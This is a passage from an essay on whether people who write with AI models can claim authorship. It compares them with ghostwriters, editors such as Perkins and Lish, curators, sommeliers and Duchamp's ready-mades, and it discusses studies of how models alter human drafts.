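A critic can answer that consent removes most of the ghostwriter's complaint. Moehringer turned down the cover credit, so he had little right to be aggrieved, however he felt. The reader's complaint remains, and neither the ghostwriter nor the model can waive it. Consent doesn't always settle the ghostwriter's complaint, though. Maquet gave up his rights and later regretted it, and writers who earn less than a living wage may not feel free to refuse. When a model writes the book, the people whose writing was used to train it may have a grievance as well as readers.

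The second difference is how much the client contributes. Agassi's two million words of talk were about ten thousand times the length of the 200-word brief. A model given only a brief that short for a memoir would have to invent the life, but so would a human ghostwriter given the same brief by a lazy client. Someone could also talk to a model for 250 hours, correct its drafts line by line and sign a memoir that was as much theirs as *Open* was Agassi's. The second premise is quite plausible in that case.

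Some readers also care that a person did the thinking. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students about taking care of each other, with a note in tiny type that ChatGPT had paraphrased the message. Students objected, one calling it "sick and twisted irony", and the university apologised. They would probably have accepted the same message from a press officer, as people accept speechwriters. That could be a case of the double standard, but the students had a point. A message of sympathy is valuable partly because somebody thought about the people it is for, and a press officer would have had to do that.

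The same probably applies to stories for some readers, who want to know that a person has understood something about grief or jealousy and is telling them about it. Others want to find out who committed the crime, and wouldn't mind if a machine wrote the story. A later section describes experiments that compare human and AI ghostwriters directly. These can show how people react to each, but not whether those reactions are justified.

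There may well be a double standard for ghostwritten memoirs. If the subject supplied the life story and checked every page, people who object to using a model but not a ghostwriter need to explain the difference. The argument is much weaker for fiction, because many people who object to an AI-written novel with one person's name on it also object to the ghostwritten novel *Nineteen Steps*, so their position is consistent.

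### What the writer can claim

The writer of the invented story resembles Brown more than Agassi, but Brown probably contributed more. Brown brought family history and research, kept sending ideas while McGurl wrote, and was involved through several drafts. If Brown seemed to claim too much by putting her name on the book, so does the writer by taking the sole byline, at least if the byline implies having made the story's creative decisions. The comparison with ghostwriting doesn't justify crediting the writer with decisions that the model made.

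The comparison with ghostwriting doesn't support the writer's claim to skill either. In the late nineteenth century, a sculptor went to court to rebut a claim that an assistant, whom the press called a "ghost", had completed sculptures he took credit for. The judge accepted that an artist could honestly use some mechanical help, but not an unlimited amount, and had the sculptor make a bust on the spot to prove his ability. In a similar test, the writer could show only the level of skill in her 500 words.

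In a memoir, the claim to authorship that ghostwriting supports best is the claim to the meaning. Agassi can truthfully say "this is what I think about my life", whoever found the words. The writer can adopt the story in a similar way if she has read it closely and it expresses something she wants to say. But Agassi had the thoughts before Moehringer wrote them down. If the story's view of the two sisters came from the model, she is agreeing with it afterwards, like someone who signs a birthday card with a printed message.

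The comparison with ghostwriting suggests that writers who use AI are responsible for the result, and more so than a ghostwriter's client usually admits to being. Kristi Noem, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed her ghostwriter when her memoir wrongly indicated that she had met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. A ghostwriter who has signed a warranty can reasonably take some of the blame, but a model can't sign one, so the writer bears all of it.

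Price's test is whether the signer will defend what is on the page, and it fits this claim well. Price adds that the signer must be able to evaluate the text, but not necessarily to produce it. This standard is useful for an essay full of factual claims, but a story contains few. The writer could defend every sentence of her story against a charge of error or theft without having written it.

Ownership of a ghostwritten book depends on the contract. Brown's publishers could sell *Nineteen Steps* because McGurl had agreed to it, and the Syndicate owned Nancy Drew because its writers had signed their rights away. In each case the rights came from the ghostwriter. The model has no rights to transfer, so if the writer owns the other 9,500 words, it must be for some other reason.

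## Editors

A ghostwriter works from notes and interviews, while an editor works on a text someone else has written. Defenders and critics of writing with AI both compare it to editing, but they disagree about who the editor is.

Defenders compare the model to an editor. Writers have always taken advice from editors and remained authors of their books, so a writer who takes advice from a model should remain the author too. Price makes a case of this kind, describing rounds of testing arguments against a model and then an "aggressive editorial pass", a process that the head of technology at a start-up could never otherwise have had. Critics compare the person to an editor, because the model writes a draft and the person corrects it. Since editing a book doesn't make someone its author, they conclude that the person isn't the author either.

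Both arguments assume that editors aren't authors. This is usually true, but editors have sometimes changed a text so much that critics still argue about who its author is.

### What editors do

A copy editor corrects spelling, grammar and inconsistencies, and is supposed to make small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice. A line editor works on the sentences. A structural editor may ask for much larger changes, such as writing a new ending or cutting a character, but the writer normally makes them.

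Maxwell Perkins, who edited F. Scott Fitzgerald, Ernest Hemingway and Thomas Wolfe at the New York publisher Scribner's, did more than most editors. According to Literary Hub's *On Max Perkins, One of America's Greatest Editors*, an extract from A. Scott Berg's biography, he helped his authors structure their books, thought up titles and even invented plots. Yet in 1946 he told a class of would-be publishers that "an editor does not add to a book" and "creates nothing". That is hard to reconcile with inventing plots, but he admitted suggesting books to authors who had run out of ideas, and thought the results were usually below their best.

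Perkins believed that editors should stay invisible because public recognition might undermine readers' faith in writers. That concern explains why publishers would leave an editor's name off a book, but it doesn't show that the editor contributed little. A better justification for leaving it off is that the writer has already produced a text and can refuse the changes. On Mag Uidhir's account, an editor who tries to bring out what the writer was aiming at is much like one of Chuck Close's printers, whose intentions were a proxy for Close's, but an editor who wants a different book than the writer does is not.

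### Pound and *The Waste Land*

T. S. Eliot probably showed Ezra Pound a draft of *The Waste Land* in Paris in November 1921. According to Modern American Poetry, Pound marked some sheets in pencil, probably then, and others in ink when Eliot returned in January. Pound improved occasional lines throughout but mostly made cuts. One long passage, about a woman called Fresca, was in rhyming couplets, and Pound complained that "rhyme drags it out to diffuseness".

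In a 1932 letter, Eliot thanked God that Pound had reduced *The Waste Land* from "a mess of some eight hundred lines to about half its size" (quoted in Literary Hub's *What Happened to the Original Version of The Waste Land*). The published poem has 434 lines, and Eliot dedicated it to Pound as *il miglior fabbro*, the better craftsman. The critic Rabaté calls the process "coediting" in *On "The Waste Land"*, but people rarely call Pound a co-author.

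After editing *The Waste Land*, Pound joked in verse that he had "performed the caesarian Operation", which makes Eliot the mother and Pound the surgeon. That seems about right, since Eliot had written nearly all the surviving lines and accepted the cuts because he thought they improved the poem. An editor can evidently remove half of a work without becoming its co-author.

### Perkins, Aswell and Wolfe

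Perkins cut a smaller share of Wolfe's first novel, *Look Homeward, Angel* (1929). TeachingBooks reproduces the publisher's description of the restored version, which puts the cut at 66,000 words, or 22 per cent. An older figure is 90,000 words, and The New York Review of Books reported the disagreement when the restored version came out in 2000.

For *Of Time and the River* (1935), Wolfe delivered three cartons of unnumbered pages, about 400,000 words in all. *A Sense of The Past*, a history of American editing, says that Perkins "blurred the line between editor and author" in turning them into a novel. Perkins told the 1946 class about one of the cuts. He argued for it in the office late on a hot night, then went on reading the manuscript for at least fifteen minutes while Wolfe swayed in his chair and looked around the room. Wolfe noticed a rattlesnake skin hanging with Perkins's hat and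 coat, exclaimed "The portrait of an editor!" and agreed to the deletion.

Wolfe considered a reason for the change and made up his mind, so the decision was at least partly his. Perkins may still have some claim to the book's structure, since he helped put the pages in order. On Bacharach and Tollefsen's account, he would be a coauthor only if he had committed himself to writing a novel with Wolfe. His motto, "The book belongs to the author", suggests that he had committed himself to helping Wolfe write his own novel.

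Wolfe later left Perkins for the publisher Harper's. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, his contract there specified that his new editor, Edward Aswell, could not change the text without Wolfe's consent. Wolfe died in 1938, leaving about a million words. Aswell made two more books out of them, creating composite characters and sometimes adding words of his own. Wolfe's biographer David Herbert Donald, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Look Homeward*, insists that Wolfe wrote these novels but says that Aswell was more than an editor. Some of what Aswell did to the manuscripts resembles what Perkins had done, but Aswell made his decisions without Wolfe there to agree or object.

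### Lish and Carver

In 1980 Gordon Lish, an editor at the publisher Knopf, overruled Raymond Carver in editing the stories that became *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* (1981), the book that made Carver famous for his spare, unemotional prose. Lish's first edit cut the manuscript by 40 per cent, according to a New Yorker essay quoted in North Coast Journal (2007), and he then edited the retyped text again. The Millions' *It's All Right to Cry* (2010) gives the total cut as about 55 per cent.

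Carver's manuscript was published in 2009 as *Beginners*, so readers can now compare it with the edited version. Lish's cuts varied widely from story to story. The percentages below come from Blogcritics' *Raymond Carver*, a review of the edition that contains both versions. The page counts come from Monti's *Il Miglior Fabbro?*, a study of the marked-up typescripts in Lish's archive.

| Carver's title | Title in the 1981 book | Cut |
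|---|---|---|
| Why Don't You Dance? | unchanged | 9% |
| Beginners | What We Talk About When We Talk About Love | 12 of 33 pages |
| Friendship | Tell the Women We're Going | 18 of 37 pages |
| A Small, Good Thing | The Bath | 78% |
| Where Is Everyone? | Mr. Coffee and Mr. Fixit | 78% |

These figures are approximate. Max (1998), in *The Carver Chronicles*, reports that Lish cut a third of "A Small, Good Thing", while Monti reports that he cut it to a third of its original length. Sources also disagree about for how many of the seventeen stories Lish rewrote the ending. The figure is at least nine in Monti, ten in Max and fourteen in a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books.

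Lish also added to Carver's stories. In "One More Thing", an alcoholic called L.D. is leaving his wife and daughter, and tells them he just wants to say one more thing. In Carver's version he says that he loves them both, and the scene continues for several paragraphs. Lish replaced all of this with a single sentence of his own: "But then he could not think what it could possibly be."

Carver wrote to Lish in July 1980 after a night without sleep, begging him to stop the book or at least delay it. He conceded that some of Lish's versions were better than his own, but asked how he could explain the changes to friends who had read the originals. Lish told Max that he remembered getting a letter and that he "just went ahead". Within a week Carver wrote that he was thrilled about the book. For his selected stories in 1988, he restored three of the originals but kept eight stories as Lish had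 edited them.

Opinions differ about whether this makes Lish a co-author. Gary Fisketjon, who edited Carver later, told Max that he edits his writers a lot or a little, but "Either way, it's their story." Brian Evenson, a scholar who had studied the archive, thought Lish was almost as responsible as Carver for the stories Lish edited. He compared them to a musical with book and music by different people. In his view, Carver supplied the characters, settings and plots, and Lish supplied the minimalist tone.

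Evenson's view fits the heavily edited stories better. Lish wasn't trying to achieve what Carver was aiming at, since Carver had told him he wanted something else. Lish also had the final say, which mattered a great deal to the judges in the *Malcolm X* case. On those grounds he is a co-author of "The Bath", but hardly of "Why Don't You Dance?", in which he mainly removed names and minor details. Carver seems to have seen the difference. In 1982 he asked Lish to help with his next book as a good editor, "not as my ghost", and Lish gave it only a light edit.

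The single name on the cover also misled close readers. *Carver and authorial intention* (2009) describes a critic who scolded his colleagues for neglecting Carver's own words, but based his interpretation of a scene on a sentence Lish had written. Of the claims in a byline, this kind of editing most weakens the one about meaning.

### The model as editor

A writer who gets suggestions from a model is in a stronger position than Carver was, because the model can't publish the story over her objections. If she asks what is wrong with a chapter, considers each answer and makes the changes herself, the comparison with an editor works well and she remains the author.

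People often ask a model to improve a passage and get back a new one. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied such requests using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three language models with various instructions, some of which asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. They then measured how much each revision changed the original's meaning.

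Even with the narrow instructions, the models changed the essays more than the students had. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion, which no longer followed, but dropped the "perhaps".

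The models were small ones from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The study also compared them with students revising their own work, not with human editors, who can change a text drastically too, as Lish did. But the models' revisions all moved the essays in much the same direction, while the students' revisions went in different directions. Perkins warned his class against trying to make Mark Twain into Shakespeare, and a writer who accepts a model's version wholesale similarly risks losing their own style.

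Wolfe spent a quarter of an hour on one deletion, but a model can replace every sentence in a chapter in less than a minute. Unless the writer compares the versions line by line, she won't know which changes she has accepted. The plot and characters would still be hers, as they were Carver's, but she would have little claim to the prose. In Price's case, models also helped to draft the essay, which is a ghostwriter's job rather than an editor's.

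### The person as editor

The critics' version of the comparison fits the writer of the 10,000-word story quite well. She received a complete text, liked it and improved a small part of it. Aswell resembles her most closely, since he too worked from a mass of text whose source couldn't object. He did more than she did in one respect, because he cut and combined Wolfe's pages, whereas she took one of the 40 drafts whole.

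People who edit a model's draft can find it hard to make the text their own. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to do writing tasks for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some pieces alone, and for the others they supplied the details and edited a model's draft of about 150 words until it sounded like them. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, as measured by software that compares styles, but they were still much closer to the model's style than to what the same people had written unaided.

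The participants judged their edited texts to be as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. They had to spend only two minutes on each draft, and someone who worked for a week might do better. The software may also have missed things that mattered to them. Still, the result is a reason for caution when someone says she has made a draft her own.

The critics' argument fails for people who edit heavily enough. Editors get no byline because they normally leave most of the decisions to the writer, but someone who replaces the characters, changes the plot and rewrites the prose no longer does that, whatever draft she started from.

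### Five, fifty and ninety-five per cent

The writer rewrote 500 words out of 10,000, or 5 per cent. If she changed one word in every twenty throughout, she did roughly what a copy editor does, and the story is much as the model left it. If she rewrote the last two pages, she may have changed what the story is about, as Lish did with eleven words. *MixDetect* (2026), a method for measuring AI edits to human writing, gives separate scores for the proportion of a text that was edited and the intensity of the edits, because similar totals can come from very different editing. The same is true when a person edits a model's draft.

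At 50 per cent, she might have written the second half of the story herself and so decided how it ends, with characters partly inherited from the model. Or she might have rewritten every other sentence and left the events alone, so that half the prose is hers but most of the plot is still the model's. The Writers Guild's arbiters require about 50 per cent from a later writer on an original screenplay, and they refuse to count lines for much the same reason.

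If she changes 95 per cent of the words, only 500 of the model's remain, and she can fairly claim credit for the prose. If she also questioned every scene, gave the sister a different job and found a better reason for the quarrel, she has decided nearly everything, and the draft was mainly something to react against. She is then the author in any ordinary sense, even though Amazon would still class the text as AI-generated. But she could also change 95 per cent of the words by paraphrasing each sentence, as some students do with encyclopedia articles, and keep every event and joke.

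The percentage also ignores cuts. If she had cut a 20,000-word draft to 10,000 words without writing any of her own, the percentage would be zero, but she would have done to the story roughly what Pound did to *The Waste Land*. It doesn't count sentences she considered changing but kept, either. Those decisions are real, although it takes less to approve a good sentence than to write one.

Finally, the percentage doesn't show who wrote the first draft. Suppose she had written the entire story and asked a model to polish it, and the model had replaced all but 500 of her words. The published text would contain as many of her words as in the original example, but the sisters and their quarrel would have been her idea.

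## Curators and sommeliers

If the writer had published her chosen draft without rewriting any of it, she would only have read the drafts and picked one after sending the brief. Curators and sommeliers also choose among things they didn't make, and some of them are famous for doing it well.

### What a curator decides

The curator of an exhibition decides what it is about, which works to include, where each one hangs and in what order visitors reach them. Curators also write or approve the wall texts. In the doctoral thesis *The contemporary art exhibition as artistic medium* (2023), Buț argues that a curator can make an argument without words by putting works side by side. Hanging pictures by date encourages visitors to look for a development, and placing a medieval carving next to a modern one encourages them to look for something the two share.

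William Seitz went further in 1960, when he curated a large Monet exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York. He took the frames off the paintings and set some of the canvases flush with the wall to bring out their flatness, which interested young painters of the time. The curator Elena Filipovic describes the show in *What Is an Exhibition?* When she first read about it, she worried that Seitz might have been wrong about Monet, but she later decided that proposing a reading of a painting is different from claiming to know what it means.

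The philosopher Rossen Ventzislavov gives a smaller example in Woodbury University's *Rossen Ventzislavov on the Art of Curation*. When MoMA was renovated, it moved Matisse's *Dance* from the main Matisse room to a stairway. Ventzislavov was scandalised until he learned from the wall text that the picture had been commissioned for a stairway.

Both decisions changed what visitors noticed, but the paintings stayed the same, and anyone could have put Monet's frames back. Gordon Lish's editing was much harder to undo, since most readers couldn't see what Raymond Carver had originally written until 2009.

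### Is curating an art?

Ventzislavov thinks curators are artists. In *Idle Arts* (2014), he argued that selecting art is itself a fine art. People who disagree usually point to the division of labour, in which artists make the works and curators show them. Ventzislavov replies that this division is normative, meaning it expresses a view about who ought to do what. If he is right, the division is poor evidence that curators aren't artists, because anyone who relies on it has already assumed they aren't.

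Sue Spaid, a philosopher and curator, answered him in *Revisiting Ventzislavov's Thesis* (2016). She agreed that the two jobs overlap and that curators' ideas add something to the works, though only for a time. But she thinks that what they add has cognitive value, not artistic value. On her view, a clever arrangement might help visitors understand a Monet without making it a better painting. She argues that exhibitions only present the artworks that the fine arts produce, so calling an exhibition the curator's artwork would be like calling an exceptional concert the conductor's artwork. Exhibitions also travel, and nobody thinks that the second city is showing an original artwork created by the exhibition in the first.

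Ventzislavov accepts that a curator's contribution is mostly cognitive. He told his university that a curator doesn't repaint a princess's face to make her look happier. But he points out that conceptual art also works by delivering ideas, so a contribution can be both cognitive and artistic. This answers Spaid's distinction well, because people value Sol LeWitt's instructions for wall drawings largely for the idea. It doesn't show that exhibitions are art, however, since lectures and guidebooks deliver ideas too.

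Spaid's comparison with a conductor also gives her less support than she needs. Many people call conductors artists, and recordings of symphonies usually name both the conductor and the composer, but nobody credits the conductor with composing the symphony.

The two philosophers were still arguing in March 2018, when they met for a public debate that ICA LA, a Los Angeles art museum, called *Boxing Philosophical*. In *The Philosophy of Curatorial Practice* (2020), Spaid argues that artworks get their meaning through exhibitions, as audiences respond to them, and she treats both the "autonomous artist" and the all-powerful artistic director as myths. This brings her closer to Ventzislavov on the importance of exhibitions, but she gives much of the credit to visitors.

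Some curators have made stronger claims for their role than Ventzislavov does. According to Buckner's *The Experimental Conditions of Exhibition Practice*, Jens Hoffmann has appealed to François Truffaut in calling the curator an auteur, a claim many people find hyperbolic.

In *Art Without Artists* (2010), an essay in the journal e-flux, the artist Anton Vidokle bases his objection on curators' power over artists. He observes that curators decide which artists the public sees and oversee the fees and prizes that artists compete for. He fears that artists and their works will become "actors and props for illustrating curatorial concepts". An artist who hopes for another invitation can't easily refuse a curator who wants credit as a collaborator. Vidokle allows that curators may have a sense of "institutional authorship", but denies that it gives them any artistic claim to the works.

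Vidokle argues that a curator can put something in an exhibition without making it art. His best example is about cooking. In 2007 Roger Buergel, the artistic director of Documenta, a large exhibition of contemporary art in Germany, invited the celebrated chef Ferran Adrià to take part. Vidokle doesn't think this turned Adrià's cooking into art, and Adrià himself said he felt like an intruder. Vidokle considers the artist Rirkrit Tiravanija only an average cook, but he counts Tiravanija's cooking as art because Tiravanija presents it as an artist.

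Vidokle is more generous to artists who do a curator's work. In 1989 Martha Rosler responded to an invitation to exhibit in New York by organising several shows about housing and homelessness, with many other artists, architects and activists. Vidokle calls the result, *If You Lived Here*, a "seminal artwork". Rosler was choosing and presenting other people's work, much as a curator does, so Vidokle must think that selecting can sometimes be art. He thinks artists gain freedom when they take on curating, and lose it when curators claim to be artists. This is a good reason for curators to be modest, but it doesn't refute Ventzislavov.

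They could all still agree that Seitz may have been the author of the 1960 exhibition as an exhibition, while Monet remained the author of each painting. This fits Mag Uidhir's account, in which a person is the author of a work as a particular kind of thing. Ventzislavov would add that the exhibition is itself a work of art and Spaid would deny it, but neither would say that Seitz helped paint the water lilies.

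### A curator in place of an author

Vidokle imagined a "nightmare scenario" in which the people who run museums produce the art themselves, or automate its production, and so no longer need artists. Someone who generates 40 pictures and presents herself as their curator comes fairly close to this. Some writers on AI nevertheless think "curator" is the right word for her.

Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, argues that AI-generated texts have a curator in place of an author. The argument rests on a distinction between three kinds of text:

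- A Traditional Text is the product of someone who intended to create it, such as *King Lear*.
- An Illusory Text looks like a text but isn't one. Vlaad's example is a cluster of rocks that the wind has arranged so that they spell out a verse of Shakespeare.
- An Artificial Text also has no author, but it becomes a text because someone presents it as one. This would happen if an artist photographed the rocks, called the picture "Shakespeare Rocks" and exhibited it as a piece of writing.

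Following Mag Uidhir, Vlaad says that the artist is the author of "Shakespeare Rocks" as a photograph but not as a text, because she merely noticed what the rocks spelled. Vlaad puts AI-generated writing in the same category because the model has no intentions, and the person who prompts it doesn't produce any of the words or know in advance what they will be.

These are weak reasons for denying that the person is an author. Alexander Lindsay shot none of the footage of the *Titanic*, and Vanessa Beecroft couldn't foresee what her 45 women would do. If the person who prompts a model isn't an author, it is because she decided too little, and how much she decided depends on the prompt and on what she does next. One of Vlaad's examples is *ReRites*, a twelve-volume set of AI-generated poetry that David Jhave Johnston arranged and edited. Editing poems on that scale may well be more than a curator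 does.

Vlaad argues that an Artificial Text can still have a definite meaning, which readers work out by asking what an ideal author with full mastery of the language would have meant by it. Vlaad applies this to *Death of an Author*, a detective novella that Stephen Marche produced almost entirely with models such as ChatGPT. Its hero, a literary critic, becomes a suspect in a murder case involving an AI company. Vlaad reads the book as a reflection on how it was made, and attributes this meaning to an imagined author, whom readers can call Stephen Marche.

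This theory seems to give the real Marche too little credit. A novella about AI and literature, written with AI and called *Death of an Author*, is unlikely to have turned out that way by chance. Marche presumably planned it. The theory also seems to give Caroline Bergvall too little credit for *Via*, which Vlaad also classes as an Artificial Text. *Via* consists of the opening canto of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian, followed by 47 English translations. Vlaad says that readers can tell it is about translation only by taking the versions together, but it was Bergvall who put them together. She can be the author of *Via* as a compilation although she translated none of it.

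### Neat rocks and playlists

The blogger Andy Masley reaches a conclusion like Vlaad's from his own experience. Making an AI image doesn't satisfy him the way drawing or playing the guitar does, and he compares it to finding a "neat rock". He isn't responsible for the rock's shape, but he might deserve some points for knowing where to look, and he can arrange it with other rocks to show people his taste. He also compares the process to compiling a playlist. He used Suno, an AI music generator, to make a set of songs in the style of shoegaze, a hazy kind of guitar rock, that captured a feeling he remembered from his teens. He thinks of this as curation, not creation, and considers the two equally valuable.

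Masley's description seems right for much casual use, and it explains why people can care deeply about AI images without feeling that they made them. But it describes how one person feels, and other users feel differently. In *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026), an interview study, content creators said that an AI image properly belongs to the user, who decides what to make, when it is satisfactory and when to stop. However, someone compiling a playlist makes all of these decisions without owning the songs.

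The comparison with rocks is flawed because a rock is on the beach before anyone looks for it, while an AI picture doesn't exist until someone asks for it. Masley could reply that the picture already existed as a possibility, since he describes prompting as a search through everything the model could produce. But in that sense every novel already exists among the possible arrangements of the alphabet, and nobody says that Jane Austen found *Emma* there. She chose it word by word. When Masley writes a short prompt, he chooses the general area, and the model makes most of the remaining choices.

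A commenter on Masley's post said there is a spectrum between curation and creation. Some image tools let users set how far the model may depart from an existing picture, restrict a change to one part of it, or draw boxes that fix where each object goes. A plug-in for the painting program Krita lets people shape the model's output as they paint. Someone who fixes the position of every object in a picture has done more than find it, though the commenter admitted that much of the fun still comes from surprises.

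### The sommelier and the cellar master

A sommelier is a wine expert who usually works in a restaurant. According to the Court of Master Sommeliers' *What a Sommelier Does*, the job includes compiling the wine list, suggesting wines to go with the food, serving them properly and training the staff. The Court, which certifies sommeliers, has four levels of examination, and the top three include blind tasting. Making wine isn't part of the job, so a person can be among the world's best judges of wine without having made any.

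This is why the comparison is unflattering to people who prompt. It implies that they have taste, which is a real skill and may take years to acquire, but not that they have the skill the product displays. A diner can thank a sommelier for choosing a good wine, but it would be odd to praise her for how it tastes.

The cellar master of a champagne house also spends a lot of time tasting, but she uses the results to make a wine. Krebiehl's *Champagne chef de cave* describes most champagne as a "carefully calibrated composition" of many base wines, which differ in grape variety, vineyard, year and method. The Union des Maisons de Champagne's *Cellar Master* compares the person who blends them to a composer, though the Union is a trade association and has an interest in such comparisons. It also says that the blend should faithfully reproduce the brand's signature taste, which leaves the cellar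 master less freedom than most composers have.

In *The Art of Blending*, the champagne house Krug describes how it makes its blends. Every morning for six months after the harvest, a committee tastes up to 15 wines without knowing which they are. It records about 5,000 tasting notes a year before it starts to consider the blend, and each member has an equal say in the decision. One recent blend, the 174th edition of Grande Cuvée, combines 143 wines from ten different years between 2001 and 2018. Reserve wines, kept from earlier years, make up 36 per cent of it. Krug says that the wines of a single year could never have produced such a full flavour. Krug has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is plausible that none of the 143 wines tastes like the blend.

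Sommeliers and the committees that blend champagne both work mostly by choosing, but only the committee's choices determine what the wine is like. The bottle a sommelier recommends would have tasted the same if she had chosen another, whereas a blend doesn't exist until the committee settles the proportions, and its taste depends on them. The committee can therefore claim to have made the champagne, though not to have grown the grapes.

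A writer who uses one of the 40 drafts whole is acting like the sommelier. She would be closer to the cellar master if she took the opening from one draft, the quarrel from another and the ending from a third. None of the drafts would contain the resulting story, and its plot would depend on how she combined the parts, though the model would still have written the sentences.

Stories are harder to blend than wine. If two sisters forgive each other in the third draft for something that happened only in the second, the person combining the drafts has to change one of them, and a few such repairs would make her a writer as well as a blender. Combining isn't always more creative than picking, though. Someone who pours the leftover wine from six bottles into a jug has made a new blend, but the drinkers are unlikely to think of that person as its author.

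### When choosing was enough

In 1917 Marcel Duchamp sent a urinal signed "R. Mutt" to a New York exhibition that was open to any artist who paid six dollars. The organisers refused to show it. An unsigned editorial in a small magazine, *The Blind Man*, defended it, and people still quote that defence in arguments about art that the artist didn't make by hand. L.A. Louver's *100 year anniversary of Marcel Duchamp's "Fountain"* reprints part of the editorial. Some people had called the work immoral, and others plagiarism, because it was "a plain piece of plumbing". The editorial's reply was that it didn't matter whether Mutt had made the fountain with his own hands, because "He CHOSE it."

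Duchamp called such works ready-mades. They are a weaker precedent than they first appear for someone who picks a model's output and signs it, because the editorial's defence of Mutt doesn't rest on choosing alone. A plumber could have chosen the same urinal for a customer's bathroom, but Mutt, according to the editorial, placed it so that its usefulness disappeared under a new title and point of view, and so "created a new thought for that object".

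Duchamp's choice also worked because everyone could recognize *Fountain* as a urinal. The editorial pointed out that urinals were on display in plumbers' windows every day, so his claim to the work couldn't mislead anyone about who had made the object. Duchamp also had the art world's attention in a way that Adrià, despite Buergel's invitation, did not. This mattered because, according to philosophers such as George Dickie, a thing becomes art when someone presents it to the art world.

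According to Taylor's *Readymade*, Duchamp said in a 1961 talk at MoMA that he based his choice of objects on "visual indifference" and that aesthetic pleasure had never dictated it. This helps to explain why he gets the credit. If he had picked the urinal for its graceful curves, and people valued the work for those curves, the urinal's designer would deserve the credit. But the interest of *Fountain* lies in the idea of exhibiting a urinal, which was Duchamp's.

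The art historian Jack Flam doubts that Duchamp was so indifferent and calls the statement "rather disingenuous" (The Brooklyn Rail, 2026). Duchamp conceded in 1965 that indifference was very difficult, because some detail in any object will always attract the person choosing it (Walker Art Center, *Marcel Duchamp Discusses the Readymade*). If Flam is right, Duchamp was a little like Masley with his rocks, and part of what he enjoyed in his ready-mades was other people's work, though the new thought would still be his.

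The writer chose her draft for the opposite reason, because she liked the story. She expects readers to like it for its characters and prose, which her choice did not create. She could use a model as Duchamp used the plumber's stock, perhaps by exhibiting its blandest condolence letter under a title that made people think about condolence letters. The blandness would then be the point and the choice really would be hers, but that is a different project from publishing a good short story.

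Duchamp ended his 1961 talk, published as *Apropos of "Ready-Mades"* (1966), with a joke that defenders of AI could use. Since painters use manufactured tubes of paint, he said, all the paintings in the world are "assisted ready-mades". Everyone does start from something that other people made, but a tube of blue paint leaves nearly everything about the picture undecided, while a finished AI draft leaves very little to decide.

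### Naming the makers

The photograph of *Fountain* in *The Blind Man* had three captions, which Thierry de Duve examines in an essay on the work. They credited the fountain to R. Mutt and the photograph to Alfred Stieglitz, and said that the organisers, the Independents, had refused the work. Each caption used the word "by" for a different kind of action, and a reader could see at once who had chosen the fountain, who had photographed it and who had turned it down.

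Curators and sommeliers also work with a system that credits the maker. The label beside a painting names the painter, and a wine list normally names the producer. Krug gives each bottle an identification code that buyers can use to look up its history. A museum could therefore display Seitz's name prominently as curator without making anyone think he had painted the Monets. It also matters that the makers came before the curator. Monet would have painted his water lilies even if Seitz had never exhibited them.

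The writer's 40 drafts have no such labels or names attached, and they didn't exist before she asked for them. She could write "chosen by" on the title page, which would be accurate for a draft she published unchanged. But few writers would want to, and the phrase would leave out the brief.

The writer's defenders can reply that this comparison ignores her brief. A curator of old paintings did nothing to shape the options she chooses among, but the brief influenced all 40 drafts before the writer read any of them. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024), a legal article, similarly defends users of image generators by arguing that they adjust, refine and assess the picture at each step, and change elements themselves when they don't like the result. This is a fair description of the people who work in Krita, but it fits the writer less well, because she sent one brief and never revised it.

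Choices can also shape later options. Botto is an AI art project that can generate as many as 70,000 images a week. Yu and Wohl (2026), in *Who Chooses the Artwork?*, explain how one of them becomes that week's official work:

1. Image models produce the pictures from prompts that the system writes.
2. A "taste model", trained on earlier votes, shortlists 350 of them.
3. The project's community votes for one.
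4. The system titles the winner by scoring random combinations of words for how well they fit the image, and the community picks a description from a few that a language model has written.
5. The votes influence the next prompts and the next shortlist.

Yu and Wohl conclude that authorship in Botto is spread unevenly across this process. The voters gradually change what Botto makes, which a curator of Monet's paintings can't do. But in a week of 70,000 images they see only one in 200, because the taste model has discarded the rest. In recent seasons the community doesn't vote in the thirteenth and last week, when the taste model picks an image to go with the twelve earlier winners. If choosing were enough to make someone an author, it would be hard to explain why the voters were authors in the twelfth week but the software wasn't in the thirteenth. A defender of the voters could reply that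 only people can mean something by a choice, but then authorship requires meaning as well as choosing.

The reply about the brief is right that the writer, unlike a curator of existing works, shaped the options she chose from. But curators sometimes commission new works, and their requests shape those works. Vidokle thinks a curator who claims a share in the authorship of such a work intrudes on the artist. The group that commissioned *Third World America* also shaped James Earl Reid's sculpture, and it eventually accepted him as the author. Shaping the options makes the writer more like a client or a director than a curator, so her claim depends on how much of the story her 200 words determined.

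## How much of the work a prompt decides

A 200-word brief leaves most of a 10,000-word story undecided. In an August 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described art as "something that results from making a lot of choices". He estimated that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices and that a 100-word prompt contains about 100, so the model has to make the rest (quoted in Willison, 2024).

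By this count, the writer in the running example made 200 choices in her brief and 500 when she rewrote part of the draft. Together they come to 7 per cent of the story.

Chiang described two ways a model can make the remaining choices. It can take something like an average of what other writers have done, which he expected to be bland, or it can imitate a particular writer, which he considered derivative. Readers may disagree about how bland the prose of the best models of 2026 is, but even if a model writes a superb sentence, the person who prompted it didn't choose the words.

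Chiang's argument is close to Neal Stephenson's point about microdecisions. Both think the small choices are part of the art. Chiang mentioned the people who offer novelists a great idea for a book in return for half the proceeds. He thought such people regard writing the sentences as a nuisance.

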